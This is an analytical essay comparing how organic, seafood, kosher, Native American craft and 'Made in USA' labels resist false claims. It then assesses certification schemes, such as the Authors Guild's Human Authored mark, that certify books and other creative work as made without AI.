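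Losing certification can hurt a real organic farm more than a fine would. If an inspector finds that a farmer sprayed a certified field to save a crop, that field must go three years without prohibited chemicals before it qualifies again, so the farmer loses about three years of premium. But if the chance of a test in any year is 5%, the expected loss is only 15% of one year's premium, even if the test always detects the spraying. A crop that pests are about to destroy could easily be worth more than that.

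Prison is a much larger threat, but prosecutors have used it rarely. AP lists only a few cases before Constant's, including that of an Idaho man who got three years in 2016 for selling more "organic" alfalfa seed than his farm could have produced. Courts can also order forfeiture, but they can recover only what the seller still has. Constant agreed to forfeit $128 million, but he had spent heavily on a failed fish farm, travel and gambling, and AP thought he would almost certainly never have paid it.

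The expected penalty therefore depends heavily on scale. A grower who supplies 7% of a national market attracts his rivals' attention and risks years in prison, while one who adds a few loads of conventional crops to a real organic harvest mostly risks a warning and a modest fine.

### Inspectors paid by the farms they inspect

Farms pay the certifiers that may have to suspend them, so a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. The rules limit this but don't prevent it. A farm that one certifier has rejected can apply to another, which must treat the application as new, but the farm has to hand over the earlier notice and show that it has corrected the problems. A farm that withdraws its application before receiving a notice must still tell the next certifier that it applied elsewhere and what happened, but it has no list of faults to hand over.

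Residue tests create a second conflict of interest because certifiers pay for them. In May 2026, the standards board considered a proposal to let certifiers charge the farm in some cases, such as when a test follows a credible complaint or shows that the farm deliberately used a banned substance. The board generally supported the proposal but sent it back for more work, mainly because of concerns about another part, which would require sellers to warn buyers about contaminated goods.

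There is little evidence that organic certifiers act on their clear incentive to be lenient. Constant's clean inspections could mean that the certifier was lenient or that an honest inspector was shown false books. The four certifiers in the 2010 audit saved money by not testing, but USDA had not yet firmly required them to test. In January 2026, Tucker listed certifiers' weaknesses as overextension, poor data, and gaps in subcontractors' competence, which are problems of skill and capacity. Certifiers also risk losing their accreditation if they break the rules.

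The best evidence on paid inspection comes from another field, pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for some factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

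Organic farms still choose and pay their certifiers. Certifiers as a group have a reason to protect the label, because their business depends on its reputation. But a certifier that overlooks a client's cheating keeps the whole fee and shares the damage to the label with all the others.

### The premium after the scandals

Official data can't show directly whether the scandals reduced the premium, because USDA's retail estimates end in 2010, the first year covered by Constant's guilty plea. Sales are a rougher guide. Americans bought more than $43 billion of organic products in 2015 (USDA, 2016), and Tucker described organic farming as a $52 billion sector when a judge sentenced Constant in 2019. Organic imports kept growing after that. The industry now hopes to reach $100 billion in sales, but Crawford (2026) reports in *What's holding organic back?* that industry representatives see doubts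 about the value and integrity of certification as one obstacle.

Rising sales of organic food make a collapse in trust unlikely. Most supermarkets sell organic and conventional versions side by side, so shoppers who no longer believed the label could have switched at once and saved money. Rising sales don't prove that the premium held, since shops could have sold more by charging less, and inflation also raises the totals.

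Shoppers had little reason to switch. Constant sold feed to farmers, so the news named a grain dealer most shoppers had never heard of rather than a brand of chicken they could avoid. Nobody could tell from the meat whether the animal had eaten his grain. Shoppers who still trusted the label would have kept paying close to the full premium, even though a substantial share of the country's organic feed grain had been falsely labeled for years.

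Honest organic farmers probably lost more than the shoppers' loyalty suggests. Prosecutors said the fraud hurt them by diluting the organic grain market. Constant's extra grain sold below the usual organic price, and honest farmers had to compete with it while paying the full cost of growing theirs.

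## What other labels show about when honesty holds

Organic food relies on yearly inspections, sales records, residue tests and the threat of prison, so it is hard to tell from its history which of these keeps sellers honest. Four other labels rely on fewer safeguards. Laboratory tests can identify a fish's species. Buyers of kosher food depend on private inspectors because no test can show whether food is kosher. A label saying that an American Indian made a bracelet is, like a human-made label, a claim about the maker. Companies can print "Made in USA" on a box without prior approval.

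### Fish species

A laboratory can identify a fish by comparing a short stretch of its DNA with a reference library, even from a fillet without head or skin. A diner who doubts her red snapper could therefore get a definite answer, but sellers still mislabel fish often. *A meta-analysis of seafood species mislabeling in the United States* (Ahles, Mireles DeWitt and Hellberg, 2025) pooled 35 studies covering 4,179 samples bought between 2010 and 2023. Of these samples, 39.1% had a faulty label, and 26.2% were a different species from the one named.

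Many of these faults are not fraud. In 17.1% of the samples, the name didn't comply with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of acceptable market names. Restaurants break this guidance when they sell eel as "unagi", its Japanese name, and so do shops that sell Atlantic salmon simply as "salmon". Some of the substitutions are probably translation errors too. Amberjack accounts for about a tenth of the substitutions, mostly because restaurants sell a Japanese fish called buri as "yellowtail", a name that belongs to a related species.

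The mislabeling rate also depends on which fish researchers buy. Among the ten kinds of seafood that Americans eat most, 13.9% of samples were the wrong species, compared with 42.5% among seven other kinds that researchers often test. Red snapper is expensive and scarce, and 83.3% of the samples sold under that name were another species. Tilapia is cheap, so sellers have little reason to fake it, and all 50 samples were genuine.

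Luque and Donlan (2019), in *The characterization of seafood mislabeling*, measured how much researchers inflate average mislabelling rates by repeatedly testing suspicious species. They pooled 141 studies from around the world and estimated that the average study finds mislabelling in 24% of its samples. They then estimated a rate for each of the 28 products with enough data and weighted the products equally, and the average fell to 8%, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%. The 8% isn't the share of all fish sold under a false name, because a rarely eaten fish counts as much as cod. Product rates ran from under 1% to 74%, the estimate for northern red snapper, which had a plausible range of 22% to 92%.

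Differences between countries are harder to interpret. *Sushi barcoding in the UK* (Vandamme, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found substitution in 10% of samples from English sushi restaurants, well below North American rates. *Fish mislabelling in France* reports a rate of 3.7% across 371 samples, but five of the six samples sold as bluefin tuna were another kind of tuna. Luque and Donlan found no reliable difference between the five countries with the most studies, so some of these gaps may come from which fish each study sampled.

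A decisive laboratory test hasn't ended seafood mislabeling because hardly anyone uses it. Few diners would send their fish to a laboratory, and according to the UN's food agency, FAO (2026), less than 1% of US seafood imports are tested. FAO also estimates that a seller gains nearly $10 a kilogram by passing off Atlantic salmon, which is nearly all farmed, as Pacific salmon, which is mostly wild. If the chance of being caught were 1%, the penalty would have to be about $1,000 a kilogram to cancel that gain.

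#### Fish that somebody does check

Cheating seems much rarer where somebody combines testing with records. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies sustainable fisheries, requires every company that handles its fish to keep certified and uncertified fish apart and to document where each batch came from. The MSC's *Seafood mislabeling rate of less than 1% for products with MSC ecolabel* describes DNA tests on 1,402 certified products from 18 countries, of which 13 were the wrong species. Investigators traced the paperwork for all 13 and confirmed deliberate substitution in two. The companies responsible had their certificates suspended.

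The council's comparison of its 0.9% mislabeling rate with a global average of 30% is too flattering, because that average comes from studies of suspicious fish. Luque and Donlan's 8% is a fairer benchmark, and the certified fish still do much better. But a member of the council's staff led the study, and the DNA test covers only part of what the label certifies. The test can distinguish cod from catfish, but it can't distinguish cod caught by a certified fishery from cod of the same stock caught by an uncertified boat, so that part of the label depends on records alone.

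Restaurants in Los Angeles also improved after researchers began checking them. Students tested sushi from 26 restaurants between 2012 and 2015, and 47% of the fish from those restaurants and three grocery shops seemed to be mislabeled, according to Loyola Marymount University. In 2018 scientists, officials and restaurants started a joint monitoring project, which FAO describes as an education campaign with continuing blind tests. *Outreach & DNA-based monitoring facilitate 3-fold reduction in seafood mislabeling* (Willette, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) found that the mislabeling rate in participating restaurants was a third of the rate elsewhere. Restaurants chose whether to join, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to take part. The FDA has also begun to accept some Japanese names, which lowers the measured rate without any change in the fish served.

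### Kosher food

Jewish dietary law covers ingredients, slaughter and the equipment that touches the food. A laboratory can find pork in a sausage, but it can't tell whether a trained slaughterer killed a cow in the required way. Food companies therefore pay private agencies to inspect their factories and ingredients. A company that passes may print the agency's symbol on its packets. The symbol is a certification mark, a trademark that others may use only if they meet the owner's standard.

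In the early twentieth century, the American kosher meat trade was notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and even murder, according to the law professor Timothy Lytton. In *Kosher* (2013), he credits the trade's reform to independent agencies with common standards, professional training and checks on one another. More than 300 certifiers now operate in the United States.

Kosher agencies, like organic certifiers, earn their fees from the companies they inspect, but each kosher agency has its own symbol and reputation. Suppose an agency has 500 clients who each pay $5,000 a year. If it overlooks cheating by one of them, it keeps that client's $5,000 a year. If the cheating comes out and a tenth of the other clients leave, it loses about $250,000 a year. Leniency is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 2%. An organic certifier has less to lose because it shares the damage with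 other certifiers.

Agencies also depend on each other. The agency that certifies a frozen pizza has to trust whoever certified the cheese, and its own name is on the box if the cheese turns out not to be kosher. Food Safety News (2013) explains that agencies therefore scrutinise the ones that certify ingredients, and the ingredient certifiers want to keep those agencies' business. The large agencies certify both ingredients and finished products, so they check each other.

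Buyers are a further check on kosher labels. About 12 million Americans buy kosher food because it is kosher, according to the Cato Institute, and only 8% of them, roughly a million people, are religious Jews. The religious buyers are likely to care whether a factory changed its gelatine supplier. The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013) notes that kosher consumers pass agencies' alerts on through their social networks. The other 11 million, who may have an allergy or think kosher food is cleaner, benefit from this attention but contribute little to it.

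Private inspection can fail badly without these pressures. The American Interest (2013) reports that a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roofs. Shoppers never saw the auditor's name on a jar, so they couldn't have avoided other companies it audited.

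Kosher certification sometimes fails too. In 2013 a Los Angeles butcher, Doheny Meats, lost its certification after a private investigator filmed staff bringing in boxes while the kosher supervisor was absent. The certifying agency's supervision had missed this, but the agency acted once it saw the film. Formal law plays a smaller part than reputation. In a study of kosher enforcement, Sigman puts loss of reputation in the first tier of sanctions, ahead of private lawsuits and consumer-protection law.

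Lytton's evidence is mostly about history and incentives. DNA tests can't measure how often kosher claims are false, as they can for fish labels, so the kosher label's good record partly means that few scandals have come to light. Organic grain also had few scandals while Randy Constant was passing off conventional grain as organic. But kosher certification has different incentives, which should expose more cheating. In *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, Lytton also finds reliable private certification in fire safety, so such certification isn't unique to kosher food or dependent on religious feeling.

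### American Indian arts and crafts

The Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 makes it a crime to sell goods in a way that falsely suggests an American Indian made them. The legal test is who made the work, whatever its style. The maker must belong to a federally or state-recognised tribe or be certified by a tribe as an artisan. Under the regulations, a bracelet that a tribal member designs but other people produce isn't an Indian product, and neither is one assembled from a kit. A similar rule for human-made pictures would exclude those whose only human contribution was a description typed into an image generator.

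For sales of $1,000 or more, a first offender can get up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. For a long time these penalties had little effect. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that nobody knew how large the market was or how much of it was fake. The Indian Arts and Crafts Board, a federal agency, had received 649 complaints over five years and judged that 150 of them involved apparent violations. It referred 117 to investigators, and none led to a case in federal court.

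Prosecutors have since brought more cases, often over imported goods. In Alaska, several people sold more than $1 million of work from the Philippines as Alaska Native art, and the last of them was sentenced in April 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Final defendant sentenced in local Indian Arts and Crafts Act case* (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Mexico Couple Pleads Guilty to Smuggling* (2026) describes a couple who sold Vietnamese jewellery as Native American. Import cases suit prosecutors because a shipment from a foreign factory can leave evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the jewellery.

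Jerry Van Dyke's case is closer to passing off AI work, because the pieces were real handwork and only the claim about who made them was false. The Art Newspaper (2023) reports that he carved masks and pendants in the style of the Aleutian Islands and sold them through a Seattle gallery, though he had no tribal affiliation. Another case resembles printing a famous novelist's name on a machine-written book. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *California Man Sentenced for Half Million Dollar Charles Loloma Jewelry Fraud Scheme* reports that in June 2024 a jury convicted a man named Haack of mail fraud, wire fraud and violating the Act, over jewellery sold as the work of the Hopi artist Charles Loloma.

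Sentences are usually far below the maximum. A Florida man who sold imported, mass-produced jewellery as Pueblo handiwork got three years' probation and a $25,000 fine (Buffalo's Fire, *Florida man sentenced for misrepresenting Indian-produced jewelry*, 2026). Molly Breivis of San Francisco kept selling counterfeits after two official warning letters (KNAU, *California woman sentenced for selling counterfeit Native American jewelry*, 2026). She got a $10,000 fine and time served (U.S. Department of Justice, *San Francisco Woman Convicted of Selling Counterfeit Native American Jewelry*, 2026).

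Larger sellers also lose what they earned. The New Mexico couple agreed to forfeit about $341,968, the proceeds of their sales, National Jeweler reports. Two other New Mexico dealers, who had sold Philippine jewellery as Native American, had to pay the Board $300,000 and give up their interest in nearly $288,740 that investigators had seized, according to Native Business. Forfeiture alone would deter a seller only if she were sure to be caught, so the threat of prison matters.

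An investigator could check Van Dyke's claim by asking a tribe whether he was a member. A similar check can't show whether an author wrote her own book, because every author is human. The Act is equally hard to enforce against a tribal member who buys finished imports and sells them as her own work.

### "Made in USA"

American companies can print "Made in USA" on their goods without applying to anyone, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices the claim afterwards. Since 1997 it has required that "all or virtually all" of the product be American, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). The FTC considers how much of the manufacturing cost is American and how far removed any foreign content is from the finished product, Diaz Trade Law explains. A company that falls short can make a narrower claim, such as "assembled in USA with imported parts".

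In August 2021 the FTC turned the standard into a formal rule for labels. Final assembly and all significant processing must take place in the United States, and virtually all components must come from there, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Before the rule, a first offender usually only had to promise to stop, but now the FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A presidential order of March 2026 made these cases a priority but left the standard unchanged, according to McGuireWoods' *As FTC Increases Enforcement of Made in USA Claims*.

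In April 2026 the FTC announced three settlements. TouchTunes had assembled electronic dartboards in the United States with foreign chips, cameras and screens. It agreed to pay $625,000 towards refunds, the most so far under the rule. Oak Street, a bootmaker that had promised no "pre-assembled components from overseas", had the tops of some shoes made in the Dominican Republic and bought soles from Brazil. It agreed to pay $75,000. Americana Liberty and a related company sold flags as American, though some of their products came entirely from China. They agreed to pay $167,743.

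TouchTunes and Oak Street sold goods that were partly American, and most disputes over AI use in books will probably also involve mixtures, in their case of human and AI work. The "virtually all" standard leaves a seller of partly American goods some room to argue, but a "Made in USA" label on a flag made in China is false under any reading.

Sellers can start making false claims when they run short of the genuine product. One company had long advertised its measuring cups as American-made, but in early 2021 it couldn't make enough of them and moved some production to China without changing the claim. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that it paid a $129,416 penalty. Ahles and colleagues describe two seafood processors who did the same with blue crab, using foreign crab meat to fill orders during a shortage. An author who has promised readers a book every two months could be similarly tempted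 to pass off AI output as their own writing.

The sanctions are uneven. The $625,000 that TouchTunes will pay equals the maximum penalty for only about 12 violations. In another case the FTC imposed a penalty of about $816,000 and then suspended it because of the seller's finances, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The flag sellers will pay about a twelfth of the judgment against them (*Flagpole Company Hit with $2 Million FTC Judgment*), presumably for a similar reason. The flag sellers and Oak Street had both received warning letters in July 2025. The FTC contacted two other companies and closed their cases after they corrected their claims. If a seller can expect a warning first, it risks little by making a false claim until the warning arrives.

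### A laboratory market for credence goods

Real labels differ in too many ways to isolate what keeps sellers honest, but an experiment can change one rule at a time. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a market with 936 students. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap fix or an expensive one, and only the seller could tell which. A sufficient fix was worth 10 points to the buyer and an insufficient one nothing. The cheap fix cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Sellers set their own prices in each of 16 rounds, and a buyer or seller who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

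Sellers could profit by cheating in two ways. They could undersupply, giving the cheap fix to a buyer who needed the expensive one, or overcharge, giving a buyer the cheap fix he needed but billing him for the expensive one. The researchers tested four conditions in every combination. Under liability, sellers had to supply a fix that solved the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the fix they supplied. Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, and under competition, they could choose among four sellers.

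| Rules in force | Buyers who traded | Undersupplied | Overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% |

Liability worked best. Trade nearly doubled, and the market achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade, up from 18%. Buyers paid slightly more, but they could count on a fix that worked. Verifiability alone did almost nothing, contrary to the theory the researchers were testing. Sellers most often charged 6 points for the cheap fix, earning 4, and 8 points for the expensive one, earning only 2. They billed honestly but could still supply the more profitable fix.

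Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% but did not reduce undersupply. Buyers traded more with sellers they recognised but were not treated better overall. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not reliably reduce either kind of cheating. Undersupply fell from 60% to 36% when verifiability, reputation and competition applied together. Even when nothing stopped them from cheating, 27% of sellers supplied the right fix in every round.

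These results probably overstate what reputation can do for a human-made label. Buyers in the experiment learned from their earnings whether the fix had worked, as a driver learns whether the car starts. Dulleck and colleagues distinguish such services from goods like organic food, whose buyers never find out what they got. A reader who cares whether a person wrote her novel is in the same position as the organic food buyer, so she has no bad experience to remember when she chooses her next book.

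The liability result needs the same caution. The software made undersupply impossible, whereas a real law punishes only the sellers who are caught. The experiment therefore supports a standard that sellers cannot evade, but it provides little evidence about a fine that few cheats pay.

### Conditions under which a label holds

Taken together, the four labels and the experiment suggest six conditions that help a credence label stay honest:

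- Sellers, buyers and inspectors agree on where the threshold lies, so that an honest seller knows what she may claim.
- Someone can test the product or trace it back to its source, and does so often enough to matter.
- There are few points to inspect. Kosher agencies visit factories, but someone checking fish would have to visit every sushi bar.
- The inspector loses money or standing by being wrong.
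- Buyers or rivals can notice cheating and have a reason to complain, as the competitor did who noticed Constant's cheap organic grain.
- The expected sanction is larger than the gain from a false claim.

| Condition | Fish species | Kosher food | American Indian art | "Made in USA" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threshold | For species, but not always for names | Yes, set by each agency | Yes, tribal membership or certification | Partly, since "virtually all" is open to argument |
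| Test or traceable chain | Decisive test, seldom used | Inspected ingredients and factories | Tribal records, evidence of imports | Suppliers' and import records |
| Few points to inspect | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Inspector who loses by being wrong | No, except under private schemes | Yes | No | No |
| Buyers or rivals who complain | Seldom, because diners can't tell | Yes | Yes, but complaints long led nowhere | Rivals have reason to |
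| Sanctions large against the gain | Unlikely when so few are caught | Yes, if losing the symbol loses customers | Severe in law, usually modest in practice | Uneven |
| Known rate of false claims | About 8% for the average product, 74% for red snapper | None | None | None |

Four cases are too few to show that all six conditions are necessary. Kosher food meets nearly all of them at once, so its success could be due to any one of them or the religious commitment of its core buyers. The other three labels each fail several, and fish is the only one with a measured rate of false claims. Diamonds, which a modest number of laboratories can test before they reach a jeweller, also fit the list, but they too meet several conditions at once.

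Comparisons within a single trade are better evidence than comparisons between labels. The evidence from certified fish and Los Angeles restaurants supports testing and traceable records, although companies chose to take part in both schemes. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports changing who picks, pays and checks the inspector. The results from Dulleck and colleagues' market support a standard that sellers can't evade. The argument for a clear threshold and few points to inspect rests mainly on reasoning from the cases, because none of these studies varied either one by itself.

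## Certificates for human-made work

Writers' associations and a few companies now offer certificates for work made without AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, runs Human Authored, probably the largest scheme for books. It introduced the mark for its members in January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to anyone who publishes a book in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Associations in Britain and Canada have since started schemes under the same name. All three schemes rely on a signed declaration by the author.

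### From application to misuse

The Authors Guild checks who the author is, but not how she wrote the book. It verifies its members' identities when they join. Other authors must prove theirs to Veriff, an online identity-checking company, and pay $10 a title, according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. The author then enters the book's details, signs a licence agreement and receives a numbered mark for that title. If a book has several authors, each must sign. The Guild limits each author to ten titles a year unless it grants an exception. That limit would keep a seller like Coral Hart, who published 200 novels in a year, from certifying most of them, provided the Guild treated her 21 pen names as one person.

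In the agreement, the author warrants that people wrote the text, and is liable if that is false. The Guild allows a very small amount of AI text, following the Copyright Office's rule for registering books. Authors may use a grammar checker that corrects single words, but using a tool that rewrites whole sentences makes the book ineligible. They may also use AI to suggest the title or compile the index, because the certificate covers only the body of the book, but they may not put the mark on an AI-generated cover.

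The Guild's position on plots is less clear. When the scheme began, it said in *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature* that research or brainstorming with AI did not disqualify a book. It now accepts brainstorming and outlining only "at a very high level", and considers AI-developed characters and plots contrary to the spirit of the mark. But it acknowledges that its definition applies only to the text. A detective novelist who took her plot from a model and wrote every sentence herself might therefore go against the spirit of the mark without breaking her warranty.

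Nobody reads the manuscript or runs it through a detector before the Guild issues the mark. The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test. Instead, it lists certified titles in a public database and asks readers to report misuse. Readers can easily catch a seller who copies the mark without registering, because the book won't be in the database. But if an author registers a book and lies about how it was written, the database will list it as human-written.

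The Guild regards both kinds of misuse as trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud, and the lying author has also broken her contract. Under American trademark law, a judge can order a false user to stop and to hand over the profits from the misuse, and can award the owner up to three times its losses. For counterfeits of a registered mark, the owner can instead choose statutory damages of $1,000 to $200,000 for each type of goods, or up to $2 million if the counterfeiting was wilful. An author who held a licence could argue that her mark was not a counterfeit. Deceived readers can't sue under trademark law, although state consumer-protection laws may help them.

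Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told the publishing journalist Jane Friedman that she thinks few authors will risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Friedman printed the answer in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*. The threat would be large enough to deter them if it were credible. Even a 0.4% chance of having to pay a $300,000 judgment would cancel the $1,200 that, in the earlier example, a modest book might earn by hiding AI use.

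The Guild may not be able to sue often. Rasenberger says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no money set aside for one, so it will save what remains of the fees. Verifying a non-member costs about $2, which leaves about $8 from a first $10 fee. At that rate, a $100,000 lawsuit would use up the remaining fees from 12,500 titles. The Guild is more likely to send a warning letter to someone who uses the certification falsely, then ask Amazon to remove the book.

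There seem to be no public reports of the Guild withdrawing a certificate or suing anyone for using one falsely. Because nobody checks the books, the lack of reports doesn't show that certified books are free of AI text.

The Guild has reasons to act when it learns of misuse. An owner that fails to control a certification mark can lose the registration, and a scandal would embarrass an association that speaks for authors.

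### The same name in Britain and Canada

The Society of Authors, the British writers' union, launched its version at the London Book Fair in March 2026. Six months later, over 1,400 authors had joined and registered more than 2,000 books, according to *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada, which has almost 3,000 members, followed in November, and close to 100 authors had registered by the morning after the launch. Both unions register only members' books published since 2020. The Canadian union set this cutoff on the grounds that machine-written books were almost unknown before then.

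The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* requires authors to declare that the text is their own intellectual creation, the result of their "skill, labour, and judgment". It accepts AI for research, brainstorming and outlining, and doesn't require, as the American Authors Guild does, that this use stay at a very high level. A novelist who took her plot from a model would qualify in Canada, while the American Guild would discourage her from applying. Both programs use the words "Human Authored", so readers can't tell from the label that the standards differ.

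Each author also has to interpret the standard alone, because the Canadian union can't advise members on whether a particular book qualifies, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The union doesn't yet accept co-written books. Authors whose books are illustrated can join, but their declaration covers only the words, so a picture book with AI-generated pictures could apparently carry the mark.

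### Schemes that examine the work

Books By People, a British organisation, certifies books through their publishers. A publisher fills in a questionnaire about its AI policies, joins as a member and registers its titles. Reviewers then look at the history of the manuscript and accounts of how the book came about. The review also includes what Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* calls "signature analysis", apparently a study of the writing style. Titles that pass get a mark and an entry in a public directory.

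The UK Intellectual Property Office has approved the scheme's regulations, which British law requires to set out what the certification mark certifies, how the scheme tests for that and how it supervises use of the mark. The approval means that the rules are in order, but it is not evidence that the reviewers would catch a book written by AI.

These checks resemble the ones that cleared Simbarashe Kundizeza. But the Caine Prize spent a month checking a single story, while Books By People describes its review as short and certification as quick. A short review could catch an author who has no drafts, but probably not one who has faked them. There seems to be no published test of how often the reviewers are wrong.

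Verify My Writing sells a seal based on the detector Pangram. Friedman reports that a text must score at least 95 out of 100 for how human it seems to earn the seal. The seal is therefore subject to the detector's errors, and an honest author could fail if an editor polished the text with AI.

Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) described a planned service called Authortegrity, with an even looser standard for "human-authored" books. It would have combined software analysis with a human check, but would have certified books that were only half human-written.

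### Pledges in music and publishing

VerifiedHuman, which Micah Voraritskul founded in 2023, has standards for musicians, writers, visual artists and voice actors. Members commit to the standard for their field, and a five-level scale defines when AI stops being a tool and becomes the creator. Musicians may need such a scale more than novelists, since a musician could write and sing the melody but have AI supply the drums. Joining is free, and members pay what they can.

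VerifiedHuman doesn't scan anyone's work, so its label is closer to a numbered promise by the musician than to an audited certification. Its founder compares VerifiedHuman to Fair Trade coffee, but Fairtrade auditors visit farms and inspect their records.

The American radio company iHeartMedia adopted the slogan "Guaranteed Human" in late 2025. It promised not to use AI-generated presenters or play songs with synthetic singers posing as people. Musicians don't apply for this guarantee, so the broadcaster has to identify the songs to reject itself. Listeners generally can't tell which singers are synthetic.

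At the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2026, 18 German-speaking publishers, including Ravensburger and Penguin Random House's children's imprints, made a similar promise about children's books by introducing a label that means "by people: written, designed, checked". Hesse (2026) reports in *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein* that authors must write the text, artists must create the illustrations and editors must check the result. People need only develop "or select" the other design elements, so the label may allow an AI-made background that a designer chose. The publishers apparently plan no independent checks.

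| Scheme | What people must make | Who checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | The text, apart from trifling amounts | Nobody beforehand; staff and readers afterwards | Free for members, $10 a title for others |
| Human Authored (Canada) | The text, though AI may outline it | The author | Union membership |
| Books By People | The book, as its regulations define it | Its own reviewers | Publisher joins as a member |
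| Verify My Writing | Text that scores at least 95 out of 100 | An AI detector | Author pays |
| VerifiedHuman | Depends on the field and a five-level scale | The maker | Pay what you can |
| German children's label | Text and illustrations | The publishers | No certification fee reported |

### Whether a signature is worth anything

Friedman argues that certification without independent verification isn't meaningful. The novelist Andrea Bartz makes the same point in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, where she writes that Mia Ballard could have put the Guild's mark on the cover of *Shy Girl*. Ballard might have done so in good faith, since she blames the AI text on an acquaintance who edited the book. Rasenberger describes liability for authors who know that a book contains AI text, so an author deceived by her editor might not be liable even though her readers were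 misled.

Friedman worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't candid. After talking to small presses that run their authors' work through Pangram, she guessed that between a quarter and half of nonfiction titles contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Her guess rests on a few conversations, and much of the AI use may have been minor, but it suggests that many authors who would never buy a fake identity might sign a declaration that isn't entirely true.

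Rasenberger replies that most authors are honest, and that every book contract already contains the author's assurance that the work is original, which publishers accept without investigating. The comparison is only partly fair, because a publisher works with the author for a year or more and pays her in instalments. It can therefore punish her without going to court, as Hachette did when it cancelled *Shy Girl*. The Guild doesn't pay its certified authors, so it has no payment to withhold.

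John Degen, who heads the Canadian union, writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), on his blog The Book (and Bird) Room, that his own declaration is "about a promise" rather than proof. He has years of drafts for his novel but doesn't want to compete to prove he is human. A promise like his is valuable to readers who already trust him, but they would probably have believed him without a logo. It helps unknown writers much less, though they need a certificate most.

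Still, a signature probably has some effect, since asking paid online workers not to use AI and adding a few obstacles roughly halved their use of it. A signed agreement, an identity check and a registration number are firmer than that request, though authors also stand to earn more by lying than the workers did.

Stricter checks would cost authors more. Friedman points out in *IMHO Writing Publishing Awards Have Difficult Decisions to Make Regarding AI* that if prizes required certificates from outside services, writers would probably have to pay for them, and that some services also require special software. Books By People's review starts with a publisher, so it suits self-published novelists poorly. The $10 mark is cheap enough for almost anyone because nobody examines the book.

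Friedman also fears that writers will report rivals they dislike. The Guild would then have to judge the accusations, and judging them fairly could require investigations that its fee can't cover.

Another objection is that marking some books casts suspicion on the rest. Sellers now release hundreds of thousands of ebooks every month, while the American and British schemes together had certified only about 7,000 titles by their latest counts, so for now a missing mark is not evidence of AI use. If most honest authors joined, readers could start to treat it as evidence, and would wrongly suspect human authors who had forgotten to register.

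### Contracts instead of stickers

Austrian publishers told the news agency APA that a blanket AI-free sticker was unworkable, and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in such stickers failing. It also reports that Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark of their own.

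A contract can handle work made partly with AI better than a sticker, because the publisher can ask separately about the outline, the prose, the translation and the cover, and decide what it will accept. But readers never see the answers, so a publisher that learns of AI use and keeps quiet can still pass off the book as human. Contracts with publishers also don't cover self-published books, where researchers have found most of the undisclosed AI text.

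Some contracts go beyond disclosure and ban AI. An objection published by idw, a German science news service, quotes a clause in which authors promise not to have an AI application "create or process" any part of their texts. Some versions of the clause list editing and translation as examples. The objectors argue that such clauses either exclude obvious uses of AI or leave authors unsure what they may do. Read literally, the quoted clause could cover an AI spelling checker, which would deter careful authors from signing but not careless ones.

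### How the schemes compare with older labels

The earlier comparison of labels for fish, kosher food, American Indian art and "Made in USA" goods suggested six conditions that help prevent false labeling. None of the schemes for human-made work meets all six.

| Condition | Human Authored | Books By People | VerifiedHuman | German children's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threshold | Mostly for text, but not for plots | Written regulations | A five-level scale, different for each field | Yes for text and pictures, less so for other design |
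| Test or traceable chain | No | Partly, through drafts and accounts | No | Only inside each publisher |
| Few points to inspect | No, thousands of authors | Yes, publishers | No | Yes, 18 publishers |
| Inspector who loses by being wrong | Partly, through its reputation and registration | Yes, but publishers are its customers | Little, since it inspects nothing | No outside inspector |
| Buyers or rivals who complain | They can report books, but seldom have proof | They can consult a directory, but seldom have proof | They seldom have proof | Staff or freelancers might know |
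| Sanctions large against the gain | Large in law, untested | Untested | Small, since joining is free | Damage to the publisher's name |

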